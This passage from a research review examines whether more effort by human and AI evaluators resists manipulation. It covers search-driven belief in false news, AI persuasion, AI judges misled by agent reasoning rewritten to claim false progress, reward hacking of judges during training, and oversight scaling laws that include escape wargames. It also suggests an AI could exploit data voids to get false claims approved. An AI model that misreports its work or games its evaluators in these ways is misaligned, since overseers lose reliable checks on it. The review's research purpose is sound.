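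The quick answer sometimes influenced the later one. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had first answered in a hurry were less accurate in their final answers than people who had answered only once. In the experiments on AI advice, answering before seeing the advice protected people from being swayed by it. That benefit may shrink if the first answer is too hasty, because people then have to overcome their own early mistake.

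Bago and colleagues changed the time limit and the memory task together, so their results don't separate the effects of time and distraction. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips limited only the reading time in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026). For two weeks, 110 people received three headlines a day on their phones, soon after major news outlets had published the stories. An AI had altered some headlines to make them false. People had either seven seconds or unlimited time to read each headline, and always had unlimited time to judge it.

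On a scale from 1 to 5, people with unlimited reading time rated true headlines about 1.1 points more accurate than false ones. Limiting reading to seven seconds reduced that gap by a quarter, almost entirely because people rated false headlines as more accurate. Unlimited time to think afterwards didn't make up for hasty reading, perhaps because people had missed the detail that showed a headline was false.

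Both experiments compare only two levels of effort and use texts that take seconds to read. They show that very hurried judgments are worse, but not whether an evaluator who has already read a long argument carefully would benefit from spending another ten minutes on it.

### When searching makes people believe false news

In all five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched online became more likely to believe false articles, even though looking something up takes more work than thinking about it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of articles that people rated as true.

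| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. As 1, with searches tracked | +10.7 | +15 |

Experiments 1 and 5 mainly suggest that searching made people less strict about what they believed, because belief in true articles rose at least as much as belief in false ones. In experiments 2 to 4, people searched after judging the article, and belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones. This suggests that searching made people worse at telling true from false, although the changes for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance.

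Experiment 5 recorded what people typed into Google and what they found. Some false stories contain distinctive phrases that reliable outlets never use. A reader who searches for such a phrase gets results mainly from sites that repeat the story, and mistakes them for independent confirmation. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void.

One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable source, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" before it. Across all the false articles, 77% of searches that used the headline or web address returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. People with less digital literacy were more likely to search using the headline or web address.

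The rise in belief was concentrated among people whose search results included unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe the false article as people who hadn't searched. These comparisons are correlational, because people's results depended on their search terms, and people who write better searches may differ in other ways.

Extra effort can backfire when the evidence it turns up comes from the same source as the error. An AI could presumably exploit this to get a false claim approved by giving the evaluator a distinctive phrase to look up, though Aslett and colleagues didn't test AI-written text. Having evaluators search for the underlying question in their own words would help.

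Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, after which their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. They already doubted the videos, which may have led them to search for evidence against the content. The study compared ratings before and after searching, so some of the fall could come from having more time to think.

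### From paid participants to ordinary life

Researchers disagree about how much these results tell us about persuasion outside experiments. One reason to take the results seriously is that people seem willing to engage with persuasive chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid in full, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A month later, 36–42% of the change in their attitudes remained.

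AI persuasion can also affect what people do with real money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that it is hard to get unpaid people to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation. Outside an experiment, most people could ignore the chatbot or leave. The effects also faded considerably, and four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to give. Decisions about a £1 bonus are also weak evidence of how people would decide about larger sums or votes.

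People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the AI, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, that share rose by only about nine points with each model, and both increases could be due to chance. Private belief rose by more than 20 points on its own scale. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a change in belief may overstate the change in behaviour.

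The two sides partly answer different questions. Experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is, but the effect on society also depends on how often such conversations happen. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main danger may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than from how persuasive each message is. An AI barely more persuasive than a leaflet could still matter if it talks to millions of people every week.

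The objections about attention and fading are weaker for people who evaluate AI outputs. Evaluators have to read the output as part of their job, and they usually decide straight away, before any effect can fade. In those respects they resemble participants in an experiment more than voters at home. But they also have a reason to look for mistakes, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners lost nothing by being persuaded. Persuasion experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily a motivated evaluator is persuaded. Motivation doesn't fully protect evaluators, though. Wen and colleagues paid theirs extra for correct verdicts, and the trained model still misled them.

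## Experiments giving AI judges more samples, reasoning or capability

Researchers can set an AI judge's effort exactly by choosing the number of votes, the length of its reasoning or the size of the model. Extra votes by the same judge remove very little of the effect of manipulation. Reasoning before the verdict helps more, though most of the gain seems to come early in the reasoning. More capable judges are usually harder to mislead, but a judge that does well on ordinary outputs isn't always harder to mislead.

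### Votes and reasoning against altered records

The best measurements come from *Gaming the Judge*, which rewrote AI agents' stated reasoning in 800 records of web tasks. One kind of rewriting made the agent sound confident and capable without adding claims. Another described progress the agent hadn't made. In one record, the agent picked the wrong check-in date, but the rewritten reasoning claimed it had picked the right one, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

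Live agents can produce the same effect. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told one agent to report problems frankly and another to reason confidently and downplay problems. The two succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points.

To see whether more effort would help, the researchers raised the number of votes from 4 to 32 for two judges, GPT-4o and Pixtral-12B, and used the majority verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the reasoning budget from 1,000 tokens to 8,000. All three are now well behind the best models.

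The paper gives the results as percentage changes in the false positive rate. These appear to be relative increases rather than percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify. With four votes, false claims of progress raised GPT-4o's rate by nearly 93%. That can't be percentage points, because GPT-4o already accepted 29.2% of failed records before any rewriting, so its rate could have risen by at most 70.8 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same manipulation raised GPT-4o's rate by 27.3 points, a relative increase of 93.8%.

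The table shows the relative increases converted to percentage points, on the assumption that extra effort left the judges' starting rates unchanged at 29.2% for GPT-4o, 41.9% for Pixtral-12B and 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judge and effort | Confident style: relative rise | Confident style: points | False progress: relative rise | False progress: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 4 to 32 votes | 23% → 15% | 6.7 → 4.4 | 93% → 84% | 27.1 → 24.5 |
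| Pixtral-12B, 4 to 32 votes | 46% → 37% | 19.3 → 15.5 | falls by 8–12 | falls by 3.4–5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 1,000 to 8,000 tokens | 23% → 12% | 3.6 → 1.9 | 36% → 22% | 5.6 → 3.4 |

On this reading, eight times as many votes reduced the effect of false progress claims on GPT-4o by only 2.6 percentage points, and it still accepted about 54% of the failed records. The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 records were failures. If the researchers used all 360, about 10,000 extra verdicts from GPT-4o corrected nine mistakes.

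The extra votes removed about a third of the effect of confident style on GPT-4o, but only a tenth of the effect of false claims. Longer reasoning removed about half of the effect of confident style on Claude Sonnet 4 and about two fifths of the effect of false claims. This suggests that reasoning is the better use of computation, although the comparison is between different models. Claude's resistance to confident style did not improve further when the reasoning budget was doubled from 4,000 tokens.

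The assumption about starting rates matters more for reasoning than for votes. If longer reasoning also made Claude better at judging unaltered records and halved its starting rate, the remaining effect of false claims would be 1.7 points instead of 3.4.

Two cheaper changes reduced the effect of false claims on GPT-4o more than the 28 extra votes did. Warning it not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect from about 27 points to 18. Replacing the screenshots with written descriptions cut it to 17.5 points, perhaps because GPT-4o could compare the claims with text more easily than with images. An evaluator who wants a judge to resist false claims may therefore do better to change the judge's input than to collect more votes.

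### Why the same judge's votes add little

Taking a majority of 32 votes slightly lowered the share of manipulated failures that GPT-4o accepted. If GPT-4o had a 56% chance of accepting each failure and every vote were independent, acceptance would have risen to about 75%, because majority voting makes a judge worse when it is usually wrong. GPT-4o probably gave nearly the same verdict every time on most records, so extra votes could change the result only in the few cases where it was undecided.

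In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model to vote several times on each item in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult for AI judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors on repeated votes was 0.94–0.97, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was lower for MiniMax models, at 0.66–0.71, but still high.

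A standard formula shows what such correlations do to a panel. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The last row of the table uses the correlation implied by Kohli's finding that nine different models were worth 2.2 independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | 4 votes are worth | 32 votes are worth | Unlimited votes are worth |
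|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (same Qwen3 model) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.70 (same MiniMax model) | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 0.39 (nine different models) | 1.85 | 2.47 | 2.59 |

Yang and colleagues used a related model to predict their panels' accuracy. The model gives each item its own probability of a correct verdict, and a high correlation means most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Its predictions for LLMBar had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent votes.

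Combining different models in a panel makes judgments somewhat more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed about which answer was better. Panels of three different models had 2–13% fewer of these inconsistencies than their best member. The improvement was smallest for strong models on difficult comparisons, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

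Averaging works better when judges err in opposite directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that some models tended to rate sentences too high for toxicity or positive sentiment, while others rated them too low. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Averaging cancels less of the error caused by manipulation, because manipulation pushes most judges towards accepting the output.

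Stable verdicts also aren't necessarily hard to change. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested judges that repeated their verdict when asked again neutrally. Many reversed it when challenged, especially if the challenger claimed authority. A unanimous vote by repeated copies of a judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge would withstand an argument.

### Reasoning before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared votes and reasoning in three small Qwen3 models, which can either answer straight away or write out their reasoning first. Each model chose the better of two answers in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning problems. The table averages the categories, and random guessing would score 50%.

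| Model size (parameters) | One verdict | Three votes | Reasoning first | Computation for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.9% | 53.8% | 62.0% | 2.2 times one verdict |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 68.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 times |
| 4 billion | 79.1% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 1.8 times |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about ten points, while using three votes instead of one raised it by less than two, tripled the cost and was more expensive than reasoning. In difficult chat, however, reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy by only two points, to 47%, compared with 14 points for the middle model and 19 for the largest. A judge seems to need some minimum ability before reasoning helps it with hard cases.

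Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts more stable under irrelevant changes, such as swapping the answers' positions or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them. On average, consistency rose from 85% to 91%. The model had the most trouble when the worse answer was lengthened, but reasoning still raised consistency there from 74% to 83%. These figures measure only whether the verdict changed, so a judge that was consistently wrong would score well.

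On safety questions, the same model scored 95% with a list of detailed criteria and 88% with reasoning. Whether an answer is safe depends partly on a policy, and a model can't infer a policy it hasn't been shown.

More recent models may gain little from extra reasoning once they already do some. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. Raising their reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed accuracy and didn't significantly change the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. But none of the answers was manipulative, and the judges also saw the correct answers, so they mostly had to compare two answers, which leaves less to reason about than judging without an answer key.

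Feng and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high improved its consistency slightly. Together with the levelling off at 4,000 tokens in *Gaming the Judge*, this suggests that a judge improves sharply when it starts to reason but soon gains little from reasoning more. No single experiment has tested one judge across the whole range of reasoning effort.

Reasoning can also make a judge easier to manipulate. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to score wrong solutions to maths problems, some of which contained remarks meant to win the grader over. When one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, was asked to explain its reasoning before scoring, the remarks tended to be more effective because the judge repeated them in its justification. Unlike Qwen3, this model hadn't been trained to reason at length, which may explain why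 the results differ.

What the judge has to decide probably matters too. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models generally and found that longer reasoning helped them resist attacks when they had an explicit rule to follow, but not when the request was ambiguous.

### What resistance costs in recall

A warning reduced the effect of manipulation on GPT-4o by a third, but greater strictness alone could explain this. On the unaltered records, GPT-4o had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 29%. When false claims of progress were added, it accepted about 56% of failures. If GPT-4o only became stricter, it would move along its ROC curve. The last column of the table shows such a shift, which lowers recall by 18 points.

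| GPT-4o accepts | Before | After becoming stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 92% | 74% |
| Unaltered failures | 29% | 10% |
| Manipulated failures | 56% | 28% |
| Manipulation effect | 27 points | 18 points |

This matches the effect that remained after the warning. The assumed 18-point loss of recall lies within the 10–20 points that *Gaming the Judge* reports for such defences across its judges. The calculation therefore supports the paper's interpretation that these defences mainly make judges stricter, though it can't rule out some real improvement. If all 360 of the paper's failures were manipulated, the stricter judge would catch about 100 more of them and reject about 80 more of the 440 successes.

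Hiding the agent's reasoning removes the manipulation completely, but it lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 points. Judges seem to need the reasoning to understand the purpose of some actions. Precision, the share of accepted records that are real successes, hardly improved.

The paper reports recall for warnings and hidden reasoning but not for extra votes or longer reasoning, so it is unclear whether the extra votes that brought small gains also lowered recall. Researchers could check this by running the same number of votes on the successful records.

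Vaugrante and Hagendorff observed a change in strictness without any manipulation. Judges were about as accurate with detailed instructions as with a short prompt, but false acceptances fell from 81% of all errors to 52%. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. With the short prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject about four correct ones. With the detailed prompt, it would accept about 11 wrong answers and reject about 10 correct ones. Anyone who measured only false acceptances would conclude that the detailed prompt had made the judges a third better.

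### Larger and more capable judges

Hwang and colleagues had 14 AI judges score incorrect maths solutions from 0 to 5. The solutions came with one of seven kinds of persuasion, such as flattery, appeals to authority, or appeals for consistency with the judge's earlier verdicts. They conclude that every judge was vulnerable and that larger judges weren't reliably more resistant. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version, and GPT-4o was more susceptible than GPT-4o mini.

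However, their measure of the effect averages only the cases in which persuasion raised the score, so it would be positive even for a judge whose scores varied at random. The table averages all the published results for the four judges they describe in detail.

| Judge | Average change, all seven kinds | Average change, appeals to consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.4% | +4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | +1.5% | +2.4% |
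| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | +1.1% | +4.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.7% | +1.7% |

Persuasion usually lowered the scores GPT-4o gave, and raised them in only 14 of 42 combinations of persuasion method and problem set. The larger Qwen model was more resistant than the smaller one on average, but more vulnerable to appeals to consistency. That weakness matters because someone trying to manipulate a judge would choose the method that works best.

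All these effects are small compared with the judges' ordinary leniency. Even without persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave wrong solutions 3.9–4.4 points out of 5 and GPT-4o gave them 2.6–3.3, though some of the solutions probably deserved partial credit. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o lowered the scores far more than removing the persuasive remarks would have.

Capability helped more in the tests by Yang and colleagues. As Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, its accuracy on LLMBar, a dataset designed to trick judges, rose from 46% to 68%. Most of that gain came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On three other datasets, the same increase in size changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +6.3 points.

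More accurate judges were also less sensitive to features unrelated to the answers' quality. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped positions, and the more accurate MiniMax models still changed 12–15%. When an answer was padded with harmless filler, the bias rate was 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for MiniMax. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to position was −0.96.

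Testing a judge on ordinary outputs is not enough to measure its resistance to manipulation. *Gaming the Judge* found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were about equally good at telling unaltered successes from failures, with a d′ of 2.0 and 1.9. False claims of progress reduced d′ to about 1.7 for Claude and 1.2 for GPT-4o. Claude therefore had a lower false positive rate partly because it stayed better at telling successes from failures, not only because it was stricter. The paper suggests that judges with stronger visual reasoning resist manipulation better because they rely more on what the screenshots show.

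### Judges that talk to each other

Letting judges discuss an output uses more computation than having them vote separately, and it often makes them worse. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model compared two answers and a second model, prompted to lean towards disagreement, criticised its verdict. The researchers then made an irrelevant change, such as swapping the answers or lengthening one of them, and checked whether the final verdict stayed the same.

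One of the judges, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, kept its verdict after a swap 77% of the time when it worked alone. This fell to 59% after one round with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, and rose only to 62% after two more rounds. For lengthened answers, consistency fell from 74% to 64% and stayed there. Some of the fall may be random, because a conversation between two models can end differently even when the question is unchanged. Repeating the unaltered discussions would have shown how much of the fall was due to randomness.

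Ma and colleagues got better results when they had the judges work separately and gave their verdicts to another model. Bias fell noticeably when this model used the verdicts to write its own, but when it only picked the best one, it was about as biased as a single judge.

Feng and colleagues also found that discussion usually made judging worse. They gave copies of one model different roles, such as critic and scientist, and had them debate which answer was better. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of inconsistent comparisons rose from 13% to 33% on easy pairs and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. A 30-billion-parameter model got worse on easy pairs but better on hard ones, where inconsistency fell from 65% to 52%. Changing the number of rounds, the roles or the order of speaking didn't solve the problem.

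Extra work helped much more when the judge wrote its criteria for each question once and then applied them to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistent comparisons by 16%. Without fixed criteria, judges seem to change their standards depending on the answers they are comparing, which may let a manipulative answer influence the standard it has to meet.

Weak judges can gain a lot from talking to strong ones, but mainly by adopting their verdicts. When Yang and colleagues paired the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GLM-5.1, a much better judge, accuracy rose by 24 points during the discussion, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so using it without the discussion would have taken less compute and been just as accurate. Part of the apparent gain may also have been a software artefact, because the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a model's first verdict. The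 researchers didn't count how often this happened.

### Fitted laws for capability gaps

Most of these experiments improve the judge while holding the manipulator fixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treating oversight as a game between a guard and an adversary. They studied how the guard's chance of winning depends on the difference in general ability between the two.

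They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the guard has a rating of G in a particular game and the adversary has a rating of H, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals the adversary's and a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. Each model has one rating as a guard and another as an adversary. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies.

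Their model of how general ability g translates into a game rating E has three parts:

- below a level g₁, E stays at its minimum, because the model can't play the game competently
- between g₁ and g₂, E rises in a straight line
- above g₂, E stays at its maximum, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

This gives oversight both a threshold and a ceiling. Engels and colleagues tested the idea by having language models write programs to play a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models found that strategy.

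They then applied the method to four games that resemble oversight more closely. The table's last column gives their estimates of the guard's chance of success when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher than the guard's.

| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
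| Mafia | As five villagers, find one hidden opponent | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Guards improve, adversaries hardly | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate of 51.7% is far better than the others, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so the judge has almost no useful ability left at that gap. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge within the range tested. But that range was narrow, the test used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset better judges were barely more accurate.

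The researchers measured how often models beat each other in these games. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no guard faced an adversary 400 points above it. The percentages in the last column come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, on the assumption that neither side reaches a flat region.

They also assume the best possible use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an adversary of equal general ability, and both sides gain one game point for each general point. Against an adversary with 400 more general points, a single check succeeds 50% of the time. Two checks across 200-point gaps each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of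 the time. With three checks, the overall success rate falls to 56%. Intermediate checks can help, but adding too many lowers the overall chance of success. The experiments tested only single checks, and in practice a mistake at one step might make a mistake at the next more likely.

The games also reward things other than resistance to manipulation. An adversary in the backdoor game loses if it can't produce a working flaw, and stronger models won more often mainly because they produced working flaws more often. They were no better at hiding a working flaw from the guard. And since the adversary must avoid suspicion to win, a guard that flagged every program would never lose, though it would be useless in practice because it would also reject every harmless program.

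The fitted slopes are probably more informative than the percentages because they show which side gains more from greater ability. In three of the four games, that was the guard. But this may change beyond the tested range. The estimates are too optimistic if guards level off first, since adversaries can keep improving, and too pessimistic if adversaries level off first.

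## Experiments in which the AI is trained against its evaluator

An evaluator that does well on a fixed set of outputs may do much worse once developers train an AI to win its approval, because the AI produces more of whatever earned approval, including errors the evaluator missed. Larger evaluators, more labels and panels of evaluators help, but none has reliably prevented the decline. The most promising results come from showing the evaluator a few correct answers and from training a critic alongside the AI.

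### How training finds an evaluator's mistakes

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems, rewarding them when an AI judge accepted their answers as correct. Each judge stayed the same throughout training and had no access to the correct answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

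| Judge (parameters) | False positive rate at the start | False positive rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Accuracy on new problems didn't improve noticeably, and it fell from 33% to 9% with one of the two smallest judges and to 2% with the other. The errors that got through were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, and the models didn't need elaborate tricks. In one, a slightly larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest Qwen judge accepted it.

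Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But three judges from different families started with almost the same false positive rate, 27–28%, and ended between 76% and 89%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with fixed tests. Its judges scored about equally before training, but the more capable ones were harder to evade once training began. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning, so better judges might do much better. Each pairing also had only two to four runs.

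*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways an evaluator's score can rise more than true quality. First, the score is true quality plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. This slows improvement but can't reverse it. Second, training can reach outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, and quality then falls. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the evaluator's training data, it may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

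### Reward models and the distance a system has moved

Developers train a reward model on comparisons in which a person or a larger AI picks the better of two outputs. They then optimise another system to get high scores from the reward model.

The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a distance between the trained system and the starting one:

KL = average of log(probability under the trained system / probability under the starting system),

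where the average is over the trained system's outputs and the logarithm is natural. It is zero before training. A system that always gives an answer which the starting system gave 5% of the time has a KL divergence of log(20), or about 3.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3 for n = 54.

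### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how true quality changes under this kind of pressure. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons, then optimised a language model against each small one. True quality, as scored by the large model, rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

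For best-of-n selection, the gain in true quality fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at

d = α/(2β),

where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero.

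Suppose the peak comes at a KL divergence of 3, which means choosing the best of about 54 outputs. If a better reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged, both d at the peak and the best achievable gain double. The KL divergence at the peak rises to 12, and the number of outputs to about 440,000. With the original reward model, the output chosen from 440,000 would on average be no better than one picked at random.

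This example goes slightly beyond the evidence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. In the example, doubling the gain takes about 8,000 times as many outputs.

For reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself, the formula that fitted best was R(d) = d(α − β log d). The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so reducing β moves the peak much further out. For example, if α/β is 2, halving β moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20 and multiplies the maximum gain by 3.7. Distances under the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a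 separate reward model.

Developers could instead avoid the decline by stopping training at the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the system for moving too far from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping early. But developers can't find the peak from the reward model's score, which keeps rising past it. They need a better evaluator, at least for occasional checks.

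### Larger reward models and more labels

Gao and colleagues varied the evaluator directly, so their results come closer to an effort curve than most in this field. β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as reward models grew, so each tenfold increase in size brought a similar improvement. The size of the system being optimised mattered less. Systems with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

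More labeled comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The 2,000 figure probably isn't a general rule. Gao and colleagues warn that some of their unpublished results contradict the finding that larger models need just as many labels to get started. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained newer reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge. For the smallest model, one smooth curve explained 99% of the variation across ten amounts of data, about three of which were at or below 2,000, so a sudden jump there is unlikely. The newer models had presumably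 learned more before training on any comparisons.

In Aouad and colleagues' results, the best achievable quality grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A short argument shows why the returns diminish so strongly:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and in the simplified model they reveal nothing about any others.
2. If true quality follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N outputs lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average.
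3. So even an evaluator that made perfect use of the comparisons couldn't gain more than about σ√(2 log 2M).

According to the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons improves quality about a tenth less than going from 3,000 to 30,000, although it takes ten times as many new labels. The safe amount of optimisation also grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. For best-of-n selection, doubling the labels therefore lets a developer choose from roughly twice as many outputs before quality starts to fall. The curve kept its shape when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The sample bounds for gamed rules guarantee a small error after enough examples, whereas this law predicts only that peak quality rises slowly as labels are added.

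Developers can also spread labels over several rounds, retraining the reward model each time on the system's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining would add βd log(k) to the final quality, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, and the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first.

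### Panels and a few known answers

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models helps when each is an independent estimate of the true reward. In practice, reward models often share errors, as AI judges do, because they learn from the same text and labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built panels of five reward models. Panels did better than single models, especially when the members' training differed from the earliest stage rather than only in the final one. But the systems trained against them still learned to exploit flaws that all five shared. Summaries became too short when the panel rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded general quality.

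Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate that four judges in their tests were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They had judges choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a single judge on average. The panel reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answer, but none of the more sophisticated ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

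Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were that good. Checking for disagreement among the judges therefore won't catch the error, and the evaluator needs outside information about what is correct.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths, rewarding it according to how likely an evaluator was to answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The model's outputs had come to include repetitions of the final answer and claims that no other conclusion was logical. Using a panel of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't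 prevent the collapse.

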